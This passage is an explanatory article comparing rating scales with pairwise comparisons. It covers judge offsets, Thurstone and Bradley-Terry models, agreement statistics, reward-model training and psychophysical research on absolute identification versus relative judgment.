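# How reliable and consistent are ratings compared with pairwise comparisons?

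## What do a rating and a comparison each ask of a judge?

Ratings and pairwise comparisons are two common ways to turn opinions about quality into data. In a rating, a judge scores one item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. In a comparison, the judge looks at two items and says which is better. Psychologists, school examiners, engineers who test video compression and companies that train language models all use one or both of these formats. The judge is usually a person but can also be a language model.

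Suppose the question is why summer is warmer than winter. Answer A explains that the Earth's axis is tilted, so the summer Sun climbs higher and stays up longer. Answer B explains that the Earth moves closer to the Sun in summer. Three judges rate each answer from 1 to 7, and on another day they see the two side by side and pick the better one.

| Judge | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
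| First | 4 | 2 | A |
| Second | 6 | 6 | A |
| Third | 5 | 6 | B |
| All three | mean 5.0 | mean 4.7 | A wins 2 of 3 |

Judges who rate answers each need their own idea of what a 4 is and have to hold it steady from one answer to the next. Judges don't need that idea to choose the better of two answers, and they can still choose when the difference is too small to show on the scale and they would rate both answers a 6.

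Both ratings and choices can be used to rank answers. With ratings, the analyst averages the scores for each answer and sorts by the average. With choices, the analyst looks for hidden scores for the answers that would make the observed wins and losses likely. This is trivial for two answers, since whichever wins more often gets the higher score. The method becomes useful when there are hundreds of answers and each judge has seen at most a few of the possible pairs.

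A comparison may allow ties or require the judge to pick a winner, which is called a forced choice. Some comparisons also record how much better the winner is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point version that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version with no midpoint. These look like ratings because the judge picks a number, but the number measures the gap between the two answers, not how good either one is. Analysts can also turn ratings into comparisons afterwards. In UltraFeedback, a dataset for training language models, the highest-rated answer to each prompt was paired with a lower-rated one.

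### Where the judge's personal offset goes

Some people mark harshly and some generously, and everyone is a little erratic. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, put this into one line for viewers who score video quality:

$$u_{ij} = \psi_j + \Delta_i + v_i X$$

The score $u_{ij}$ that judge $i$ gives item $j$ is the item's true quality $\psi_j$, plus the judge's personal offset $\Delta_i$, plus random error $v_i X$. $X$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution for each score, and $v_i$ sets how erratic the judge is. *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019) traces the basic equation to a 2014 publication and gives a 2015 extension in which part of the random error depends on the item, since some items are harder to judge than others.

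Let A have a true quality of 5 and B a true quality of 4. A harsh judge with an offset of −1 rates only A, and a generous judge with an offset of +1 rates only B. Even with no random error at all, A scores 4 and B scores 5, which is the wrong way round. Now let one judge compare the two. The judge forms an impression of each answer and reports the sign of the difference:

$$(\psi_A + \Delta_i + v_i X_A) - (\psi_B + \Delta_i + v_i X_B) = \psi_A - \psi_B + v_i (X_A - X_B)$$

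The offset has dropped out. It makes no difference whether the judge is harsh or generous, because the same harshness falls on both answers.

Subtracting two ratings by the same judge also removes the offset, so this argument for comparisons, the main theoretical one, is easy to oversell. If every judge rates every item, each item's average includes the same average offset, so the order of the items doesn't change. If judges rate different but overlapping sets, the analyst can estimate the offsets. In the procedure in ITU-T P.913, an international standard for video quality tests, the analyst calculates each item's mean score, finds how far each judge's scores are above or below those means on average, and subtracts that amount from the judge's scores. Li and colleagues repeat these steps until the estimates settle, and they give erratic judges less weight.

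If the equation were complete, a judge's two ratings would contain all the information in the judge's comparison, plus the size of the gap. A comparison can do better than ratings only because of something the equation omits, and there are several possibilities. Real scales force judges to round to whole numbers. A judge's offset may drift from one day to another. Judges may stretch the scale differently as well as shift it. Seeing two items side by side may also reduce the random error itself, but algebra can't settle whether it does.

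In practice, judges differ widely in how they use a rating scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting judge 150 paintings by both rating and comparison, with five specialists for each of three categories of painting. On a scale of 1 to 5, the specialists' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, though some of that spread may come from the paintings, since each specialist saw only one category. They differed even more in how often they used the ends of the scale. One gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time and another did so 81% of the time, although all of them could consult reference paintings for the levels of the scale. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores does not correct for this difference. Comparisons avoid the problem because a judge who stretches the scale still picks the better painting.

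However, comparisons are subject to other habits of the judge. In the same experiment, specialists chose the painting labelled A in anywhere from 52.8% to 70.0% of pairs, and declared ties in 0% to 25.7%. A preference for one side of the screen, or a readiness to call things equal, directly affects the judged difference between the two items, so it does not cancel out.

### From choices to scores

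The idea that impressions fluctuate is much older than the equation above. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that one person, shown the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions, will not always pick the same one. He made that inconsistency the unit of measurement. If each specimen wins half the time, the two sit at the same point on the scale, and the more lopsided the result, the further apart they are. His general law is

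$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two specimens. The spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impression of each specimen fluctuates, and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations within a single judgment. The term $x_{12}$ is the observed share of wins, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1.

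Thurstone then simplified the law in steps. The simplest version, Case V, takes all the spreads to be equal, uses that spread as the unit, and sets the correlation to zero:

$$S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12}$$

The constant is the square root of 2. It appears because the difference between two independent impressions fluctuates more than either impression does alone.

If answer A is one point better than answer B, and the impression of each fluctuates with a standard deviation of one point, the model predicts that A wins 76% of the time. An analyst starts with the win rate and calculates the gap. A rate of 76% corresponds to 0.71 standard deviations, and multiplying 0.71 by 1.4142 gives a gap of 1 point. If B also beats a third answer, C, 76% of the time, then C is one point below B, and A should beat C in 92% of comparisons. The analyst can predict this without having anyone compare A with C.

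Thurstone wrote that Case V's equal spreads should not be assumed without an experimental test. He also saw two reasons why the correlation might not be zero. A judge in a generous mood sees more excellence in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast lowers it, because a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse. With a correlation of 0.5, the same one-point gap produces 84% wins instead of 76%, and an analyst who assumes Case V would report a gap of 1.4 points.

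The hidden scores reflect how consistently one item beats another, not how much better it is. If every judge always finds A slightly better than B, A wins every comparison, and the gap between their scores in the model can grow without limit.

In the training of AI systems a close relative of Case V does most of the work. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

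$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the hidden scores. The units are different, so a win rate of 76% now corresponds to a gap of 1.15. Two such gaps in a row predict that A beats C 91% of the time, compared with 92% under Case V. For most purposes the two models are interchangeable. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

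Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. An analyst therefore cannot tell from comparisons alone whether A and B are both excellent or both dreadful. Ratings are better for this if the points on the scale have a shared meaning, such as "5: correct, clear and notably helpful". Even then, ratings depend on how generous the panel is. Li and colleagues point out that their model fits equally well if every item is a little worse and every judge a little more generous, so they set the average offset to zero by convention.

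### Agreeing and being right

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from the items, as opposed to noise or differences between judges. If true quality has a variance of 1 across items, offsets have a variance of 0.5 across judges, and random error adds another 0.5, the reliability of a single rating is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. Removing the offsets, either by subtracting them or by changing the format, raises reliability to 1 divided by 1.5, or 0.67, even though the judges are no more perceptive than before.

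Many studies report agreement as evidence of reliability. Inter-rater agreement is how much different judges agree about the same items, and intra-rater agreement is how consistently one judge gives the same answer when asked again. Zhao and colleagues measured intra-rater agreement by repeating 30 pairs within each specialist's comparisons, with at least ten other pairs in between. The specialists repeated their earlier answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Raw percentages like these include matches that occur by chance, so many studies report kappa or alpha, which correct for them.

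*Validity* is how far the judgments track the quality they are meant to measure, and agreement doesn't guarantee it. Suppose five judges of the question about summer all believe that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer. They all rate B at 6 and A at 3, they all choose B over A, and they do the same a month later. Inter-rater and intra-rater agreement are perfect in both formats, but the judges have ranked the answers in the wrong order for correctness, because the northern summer falls when the Earth is near its farthest point from the Sun. A comparison cancels a judge's individual tendencies when they affect both answers equally, but it doesn't remove a mistake that all the judges share about one of the answers.

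Less obvious versions of this appear in data for training language models. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and for sycophantic ones, which flatter users or agree with what they already believe. Judges who share these preferences will agree with one another more. He also notes that the answer a judge chooses is often not correct in any absolute sense, since the judge only had to prefer it to the alternative.

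### Reward models and the usual claim for comparisons

A reward model is trained on human or AI judgments to take a prompt and an answer and return a single score. Developers use that score to train another model or to select among its outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward model to people's choices between pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They used the Bradley-Terry formula but allowed for a 10% chance that the person answered at random, so even a huge gap in score predicts only a 95% chance of winning. For language models, developers usually train the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. This penalty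 is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.27 when the chosen answer is ahead by 1.15. This method uses only which answer won, so judges never have to agree on what a 4 means. According to Lambert, most preference training works this way, and *Lecture 8* adds that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Developers who collect graded comparisons commonly reduce them to a winner and a loser before training.

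Part of the case for this practice is the belief that people judge more reliably when they compare than when they rate. Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Separation*, call comparisons "more reliable, more consistent, and cognitively easier" than ratings. They credit Thurstone's law with having established that people are more consistent when they compare, but Thurstone's paper shows how to build a scale from comparisons and doesn't test them against ratings. Christiano and colleagues were more careful, reporting that comparisons were "easier for humans to provide in some domains" and equally useful for learning what people prefer.

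Two studies directly support the claim. Zhao and colleagues found that their specialists agreed more on comparisons than on ratings, and *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports the same for people who judged image captions. But the claim combines speed, consistency and validity, and a format can be quicker without being more consistent, or more consistent without being more valid. Comparisons may also look more consistent only because a choice between two options leaves less room to disagree than a choice among seven. To test the claim, researchers need to have the same judges assess the same items in both formats, and put the two kinds of agreement on a common scale before comparing them.

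## How can agreement on a scale be compared with agreement on a choice?

Two judges who choose between two answers by flipping coins will agree half the time. If they instead pick ratings at random from a seven-point scale, they will agree one time in seven. Kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement, but a corrected score for ratings is still not equivalent to one for choices.

### Measures of agreement

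Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, use an example from obstetrics. Two experts sorted 33 recordings of fetal heart rate into three categories:

| | Expert 2: normal | Expert 2: suspicious | Expert 2: pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: normal | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Expert 1: suspicious | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Expert 1: pathological | 0 | 0 | 6 |

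*Raw agreement*, $p_o$, is the share of items that both judges put in the same category, here 23 of 33, or 69.7%. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To find the chance agreement $p_e$, the analyst multiplies the two judges' shares for each category and adds up the products. The first expert called 14 recordings normal and the second called 10 normal, so by chance they would both say "normal" 13% of the time. Chance agreement across all three categories is 32.6%, and kappa is 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

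This kappa treats a confusion of normal with pathological as no worse than a confusion of normal with suspicious. *Quadratically weighted kappa* multiplies each disagreement by the square of its distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k} (j-k)^2\, p_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} (j-k)^2\, p_{j\cdot}\, p_{\cdot k}}$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is the share of items that the first judge put in category $j$ and the second in category $k$, $p_{j\cdot}$ is the first judge's overall share in category $j$, and $p_{\cdot k}$ is the second judge's in category $k$. In all ten disagreements in the table, the judges' ratings are only one step apart, so the weighted kappa is higher, at 0.77.

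*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same structure, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of judges and for incomplete data, and its chance level comes from everyone's scores pooled together, not from each judge's own habits. For ordered scales, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the squared distance between scores $c$ and $k$ as

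$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

where $n_g$ is the number of times the judges used score $g$. A step across a crowded part of the scale counts for more than a step across an empty part. For the heart recordings, this alpha is also 0.77.

The *intraclass correlation* treats scores as quantities and divides up their variance:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

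This is the absolute version, the reliability of a single rating as defined earlier. The consistency version leaves out the variance between judges. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) gives its estimate from $k$ judges' ratings as $(MS_R - MS_E)/(MS_R + (k-1)MS_E)$, where $MS_R$ is the mean square between items and $MS_E$ is the residual mean square.

Raw agreement and unweighted kappa suit choices. Weighted kappa, ordinal alpha and the intraclass correlation suit scales, because they count small disagreements less than large ones. Raters choosing between two options can only agree or disagree, so weighted kappa reduces to unweighted kappa.

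Measures of agreement can differ widely even on a single set of ratings. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The ordinary (Pearson) correlations between judges were 0.17 to 0.18, but ordinal alpha was 0.014. Correlation ignores differences between the judges' average ratings, which were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The absolute intraclass correlation was 0.116 for a single judge and 0.282 for the average of all three, since averaging cancels some of the error.

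The choice of statistic can also change which task looks more reliable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to rate pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale for overall similarity and for similarity of meaning. Annotators agreed more about overall similarity by ordinal alpha (0.373, versus 0.329 for meaning), but their ratings were within one point of each other more often for meaning (81.5%, versus 78.1% for overall similarity).

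### One level of noise, several numbers

Kappa has a simple form for choices if each judge picks A and B equally often. Chance agreement is then 50%, so

$$\kappa = 2p_o - 1$$

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of long AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time. Doubling 0.714 and subtracting 1 gives 0.428, the value they report for Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges.

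To compare agreement on ratings with agreement on choices, an analyst needs to know how often two judges whose ratings have a given correlation would order a pair of items the same way. Suppose the two judges' scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. For a random pair of items, the difference between one judge's two scores also has correlation $r$ with the difference between the other judge's. The judges agree on the order when these differences have the same sign.

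The probability of this comes from geometry. Two normal variables with correlation $r$ behave like the shadows of one randomly pointing arrow on two lines, where the cosine of the angle between the lines is $r$. The shadows have opposite signs for a share of directions equal to that angle divided by 180 degrees. When $r$ is 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so the judges disagree a third of the time. In general,

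$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. At $r = 0.5$ the judges order 66.7% of pairs the same way, and kappa is 0.33. At $r = 0.7$ the figures are 74.7% and 0.49, and at $r = 0.9$ they are 85.6% and 0.71.

Now suppose that the judges with $r = 0.5$ round their impressions to a seven-point scale, where each point covers half a standard deviation and the two end points take in everything beyond. They have the same perception throughout, but an analyst could report any of these numbers:

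| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation before rounding | 0.50 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa, seven-point ratings | 0.47 |
| Exact matches, seven-point ratings | 24% |
| Unweighted kappa, seven-point ratings | 0.10 |
| Same choice on a random pair | 66.7% |
| Kappa for those choices | 0.33 |

A researcher who favours comparisons could cite agreement of 66.7% for comparisons and 24% for ratings, or a kappa of 0.33 for comparisons and 0.10 for ratings. One who favours ratings could cite 0.47 for ratings and 0.33 for comparisons. All of these differences come from how agreement is calculated.

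Agreement figures also depend on how many judges they describe. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert and Kucherenko, 2021) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.62 and a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.14 for ratings, from 1 to 5, of how human-like an animated character's gestures were. The correlation describes the average of 12 people's ratings, while the kappa describes one person's. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ judges, $k\rho/(1 + (k-1)\rho)$, turns a single-judge reliability $\rho$ of 0.14 into 0.66 for 12 judges, so the two figures indicate nearly the same level of agreement.

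The conversion also affects what counts as a good result for a model. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, and their best model matches 65.68% of them. This bound is too low, because 71.4% is the agreement between two experts, who both make errors. Under the normal model, it corresponds to a correlation of 0.62 between experts. This correlation is the reliability of a single expert, and its square root, 0.79, is the expert's correlation with the quality that the experts perceive in common. A model that scored this quality perfectly would agree with a single expert 79% of the time. It would agree even more often with the majority of three experts, which Lv and colleagues use to set their labels.

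### Ties

The formats also differ in how often they produce ties. A judge who uses all $K$ points of a scale equally often will give two random items the same score in about $1/K$ of pairs, and uneven use produces more ties. On the seven-point scale above, each judge ties 15% of pairs. A forced choice allows no ties. Adding a tie option gives the judge three possible answers instead of two, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

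Analysts handle ties in different ways. Suppose two judges compare A with B in 100 pairs. They pick the same winner in 60 pairs and opposite winners in 10. In another 20 pairs, one judge picks a winner and the other declares a tie, and in the last 10 both declare a tie. Each judge picks A 40 times, picks B 40 times and declares 20 ties.

| Rule | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
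| Strict: only identical answers agree | 70% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Half credit when one judge declares a tie | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Soft: only opposite winners disagree | 90% | 68% | 0.69 |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 86% | 50% | 0.71 |

Every row uses the same judges' answers. Subtracting chance narrows the differences between the rules but doesn't remove them. It also changes the order of the rules, since the soft rule gives the highest raw agreement but dropping ties gives the highest kappa. Giving half credit is equivalent to placing A, tie and B on a three-point scale and weighting disagreements by their distance on that scale.

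If ratings produce ties and the comparisons are forced choices, strict scoring is unfair to the ratings. A judge who sees no difference between two items has to guess in a forced choice, and some of those guesses will match by luck. The nearest equivalent for ratings is to break each tie at random, which gives 75% agreement and a kappa of 0.50 in the example. Dropping tied ratings is unfair to the comparisons, because it removes the pairs the judge found hardest from the rating data but leaves them in the comparison data.

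A finer scale produces fewer ties, but it adds information only up to a point. Wolfert and Kucherenko cite an experiment by Simms and colleagues in which people filled in the same personality questionnaires with between two and eleven response options. Four or fewer options often reduced precision, and more than six generally gave no improvement.

### Skewed answers and verbal labels

Kappa can be low even when judges agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary ophthalmologists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. One examiner passed 58 dogs and the other 53, so chance alone would have produced 86% agreement. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data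 so that about half the dogs passed but the examiners still agreed on 53, kappa rose to 0.77.

The low kappa is informative, because two examiners who pass almost every dog give little evidence that they can recognise an unfit one, and these two agreed on only one such dog. But kappas are hard to compare between datasets that are skewed differently. Ratings of outputs from a good AI system tend to have this problem, because most scores fall near the top. Some researchers omit chance correction in such cases. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), which tests artificial counselling conversations, reports alpha for most qualities but only the share of sessions with consensus for safety, because unsafe sessions were rare.

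With comparisons, the analyst can change the skew by relabelling the options. Suppose two judges each prefer a new system to an old one in 90% of pairs, and their exceptions are independent. They agree 82% of the time. If the labels are "new" and "old", chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. If the labels are "left" and "right", with sides assigned at random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. The first kappa measures whether the judges agree on which pairs are exceptions, while the second also counts their agreement that the new system is usually better.

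Verbal labels add to the confusion because they differ between schemes. Lv and colleagues call their 0.428 "moderate", following a widely used scheme by Landis and Koch, but a scheme in *Medical Diagnostic Tests* classes everything from 0.40 to 0.59 as weak. Kowalska and colleagues describe the cut-offs for kappa as "somewhat arbitrary". For alpha, *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* sets the threshold for acceptable agreement at 0.667.

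Labels such as "excellent" and "weak" are especially misleading when comparing agreement on ratings with agreement on choices. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* calls an intraclass correlation above 0.75 excellent. If two judges' scores correlate at 0.75 and the analyst turns them into choices, the expected kappa is 0.54, which *Medical Diagnostic Tests* would class as weak.

### Dropping disputed items

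Researchers often discard items on which judges disagree, which makes the dataset cleaner but also raises the reported agreement. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, so each judge picks the better answer 90% of the time, and half are so close that judges guess. Two judges agree on 82% of the easy pairs, 50% of the close ones and 66% overall, which gives a kappa of 0.32. Without the close pairs, kappa doubles to 0.64.

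In practice, the analyst has to use the judges' answers to tell which pairs are close. Keeping only the pairs on which three judges are unanimous would retain 49% of the pairs in this example. Those three judges would then agree 100% of the time because the filter removes every disagreement, but a fourth judge would match the remaining labels only about 80% of the time. Lv and colleagues found unanimity in 57.8% of their comparisons, so the same filter would have raised their agreement from 71.4% to 100% by discarding over two-fifths of the data.

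Agreement also depends on which items are selected for judging. Lv and colleagues wanted difficult pairs, so they removed weak reports and kept the two best for each query. This lowers agreement, so their 71.4% is not comparable with a figure from a study that pairs good reports with bad ones. Vanbelle and colleagues stress that reliability depends on how varied the items are, so the same judges will look less reliable when the items are similar. Removing careless judges is safer if the test of carelessness doesn't depend on their opinions. Wolfert and Kucherenko excluded 30 of their 130 participants for failing attention checks that told them which answer to select.

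### A fair test

A fair test uses the same judges and items for both formats, with half of the judges starting with ratings and half with comparisons. For every pair a judge compared, the analyst records which item that judge rated higher, or a tie. Both formats then yield a winner or a tie for each judge and pair, so the analyst can apply the same tie rule and statistic to both. The conversion also removes differences caused by some judges rating everything higher or lower than others do.

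Wolfert and Kucherenko came close to this design. Their 100 remaining participants judged the same pairs of videos in both formats, some starting with ratings and others with comparisons, and could answer "equal" in the comparisons. Agreement was higher for comparisons on both measures. For the average of 12 people, the intraclass correlation was 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for comparisons, a difference of 0.15 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.27). For a single person, the quadratically weighted kappa was 0.14 for ratings and 0.23 for comparisons, a difference of 0.09 (interval 0.03 to 0.16). The intraclass correlation was the absolute version, which is lower when some people rate more harshly than others, so differences in harshness may explain some of the 0.15 gap.

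Zhao and colleagues removed the offsets by turning each specialist's answers into a ranking of 50 paintings. They then calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic quality. Each specialist gave a painting one rating per quality but saw it in about 24 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgments. Ratings also produce ties. Even if a specialist spreads five scores evenly over 50 paintings, 18% of pairs are tied.

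A researcher who cares more about the final order of the items than about single judgments can reasonably compare ratings and pairwise comparisons using rankings or fitted scores. For each format, the researcher can split the judges into two groups, calculate scores from each group, and correlate the two sets of scores. Both formats then have a correlation that can be compared. Research on educational marking often reports a different figure for pairwise comparisons, scale separation reliability, which is calculated from the fitted scores and doesn't measure agreement between judges.

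The analyst should calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the formats, not just for each format. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly resamples the data with replacement, recalculates the difference each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. The analyst should resample the judges as well as the items if the conclusion is meant to apply to other judges. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated their three judges as fixed, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of language models were statistically significant, but none were when they treated the judges as a sample from a larger population.

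## Why is it easier to tell two things apart than to label one?

Most people can hear that one musical note is higher than another, but few can name a note they hear on its own. The belief that people judge better when they compare is based on laboratory evidence of this gap. Psychologists study the gap with a task called *absolute identification*. A listener learns a set of tones numbered from lowest to highest, hears them one at a time in random order, and tries to give each its number. The experimenter usually reveals the correct number after each answer.

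In Pollack's experiments, published in the early 1950s, listeners never confused tones when there were only two or three. They made a few mistakes with four, frequent mistakes with five or more, and a great many with fourteen.

### The ceiling on labels

The share of correct labels is hard to compare between a set of two tones and a set of fourteen, so psychologists calculate the information that the labels transmit, in bits:

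$$T = \sum_{s,r} p(s,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,r)}{p(s)\,p(r)}$$

Here $p(s,r)$ is the share of trials on which tone $s$ received label $r$, and $p(s)$ and $p(r)$ are the overall shares of that tone and that label. Perfect labelling of $N$ equally common tones transmits $\log_2 N$ bits, which is 1 bit for two tones, 2 for four and 3.8 for fourteen. Suppose a listener hears eight equally common tones and always knows which pair a tone belongs to (the lowest two, the next two and so on), but guesses which of the two it is. Half the labels are wrong, and $T$ is 2 bits, the same as for perfect labelling of four tones.

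As Pollack added tones, $T$ rose to about 2 bits and then levelled off at around 2.5. Psychologists call this ceiling the *channel capacity*. Since $2^{2.5}$ is 5.7, a listener can sort tones into about six classes without error, no matter how many tones there are. With fourteen tones, a label narrows the possibilities to two or three. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) puts the ceiling in Pollack's data slightly lower, at 2.3 bits, or about five classes.

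Poor hearing does not explain the ceiling. Changing the range of frequencies by a factor of 20 made little difference. Listeners who could label five high tones in one session and five low tones in another could not label all ten together. Stewart and colleagues describe a similar result from Lacouture and Marley, whose participants labelled two neighbouring stimuli almost perfectly when those were the only two, but confused them when they were part of a larger set.

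A finer scale doesn't let people convey more information either. Hake and Garner asked people to judge the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others could choose only from the positions that occurred. Both groups conveyed about 3.25 bits per judgment.

The ceiling does rise when stimuli vary in more than one way, but by less than the sum of the separate ceilings:

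| What varied | Ceiling (bits) | Classes without error | Sum of separate ceilings (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 4 | |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 | |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 | |
| Position on a line | 3.25 | 10 | |
| Saltiness and sweetness | 2.3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Pitch and loudness | 3.1 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Position in a square | 4.6 | 24 | 6.5 |

Pollack and Ficks varied the most properties of a tone, six in all, including pitch, loudness, duration and location. Each had five possible values, which made 15,625 different tones, and listeners rated every property separately. Their ratings transmitted 7.2 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 150 classes of tone. That is only 1.2 bits per property, so people can judge many properties at once but can distinguish little more than two levels of each.

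### How much better are people at telling tones apart?

Stewart and colleagues asked 120 students to label six, eight or ten tones, each 6% or 12% higher in frequency than the one below. On average, the labels transmitted between 1.26 and 1.52 bits of information, which is not enough to separate even three tones perfectly. Yet students gave a higher number than the previous tone's for a lower tone, or a lower number for a higher tone, in only 1.2% of answers.

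The contrast is real, but it makes comparisons look better than they are. With ten tones in random order, four out of five changes are larger than one step, so most of these implied comparisons were easy. A comparison also has only two possible answers, so it can transmit at most 1 bit. A listener can therefore be nearly perfect at comparing and still provide less information per answer than one who makes many mistakes with labels. Even labels that are wrong by a step or two will put distant tones in the right order.

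Stewart and colleagues cite stronger evidence from other research, in which people's numerical estimates of a stimulus typically vary about a hundred times as much as their judgments of barely noticeable differences between the same stimuli.

### Labelling as a series of comparisons

Stewart and colleagues propose that people label a tone by comparing it with the previous one, whose number they have just been told, and working out the new number from that comparison, rather than by relying on a long-term memory of what each tone sounds like. This is the *relative judgment model*.

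Let $X_n$ be the frequency of the tone on trial $n$. The listener perceives its difference from the last tone as

$$D_n = A \ln\frac{X_n}{X_{n-1}}$$

where $A$ is a constant, so that equal ratios of frequency sound like equal steps. Memories of earlier differences then leak into the current one:

$$D_n^C = D_n + \alpha_1 D_{n-1} + \alpha_2 D_{n-2} + \dots$$

The weights $\alpha$ lie between 0 and 1 and get smaller for older differences. The listener divides the result by $\lambda$, the perceived size of one step, and adds it to $F_{n-1}$, the correct number of the previous tone:

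$$R_n = F_{n-1} + \frac{D_n^C}{\lambda} + \rho Z$$

$Z$ is random error with a fixed spread, and $\rho$ is the number of labels still possible. With ten tones, if the last one played was number 4 and the new one is higher, six labels remain. If the last was number 6, four remain, and the error shrinks in proportion. The listener then answers with approximately the nearest label to $R_n$. The match is not exact because the model shifts the boundaries between labels slightly to make correct answers as frequent as possible.

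Suppose the last two tones were 8 and then 3, and the new one is 6. The tone has risen three steps after falling five. If $\alpha_1$ is 0.1 and we ignore everything else, the listener perceives a rise of only 2.5 steps and answers 5.5, because the earlier fall pulls the answer down towards 3.

This leakage accounts for an odd pattern in the data. If the listener has learned the step size correctly, and $S_n$ is the true number of the tone, the equations combine into

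$$R_n = S_n + \alpha_1 S_{n-1} - (\alpha_1-\alpha_2) S_{n-2} - (\alpha_2-\alpha_3) S_{n-3} - \dots + \rho Z$$

Answers should therefore lean towards the last tone, which psychologists call *assimilation*, and away from earlier ones, which they call *contrast*. Holland and Lockhead found this for loudness in 1968, according to *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (2018), with assimilation to the previous sound and contrast with those two to five trials back. When Stewart and colleagues fitted the model to their own data, $\alpha_1$ was 0.112, $\alpha_2$ was 0.101 and $\alpha_3$ was 0.076. The predicted contrast is therefore tiny for the tone two trials back and larger for the tone three trials back, as in their data.

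Stewart and colleagues also tested the model by giving false feedback. Nineteen students labelled ten widely spaced tones, and on 5% of trials the announced answer was wrong by one step. The students' next answer moved in the direction of the error by an average of 0.57 of a step. The model predicts a full step, and they suggest the shift may have been smaller because people also use their memory of the tone before last.

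An earlier experiment by Stewart and Chater suggests that the previous sound does more than bias people's judgments. Participants labelled the loudness of sounds at eight levels, each played at random as a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one trial to the next, the previous sound influenced their answers less, but they were also less accurate. If people judged each sound on its own and the previous one only biased their answers, weakening its influence should have made them more accurate.

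### The case against the model

In 2007 Brown, Marley and Lacouture pointed out that the model predicts people will do badly after a large jump. When tone 10 follows tone 1, nine labels are still possible, so the predicted error is largest. But in Lacouture's experiment on line lengths, people were most accurate after the largest jumps.

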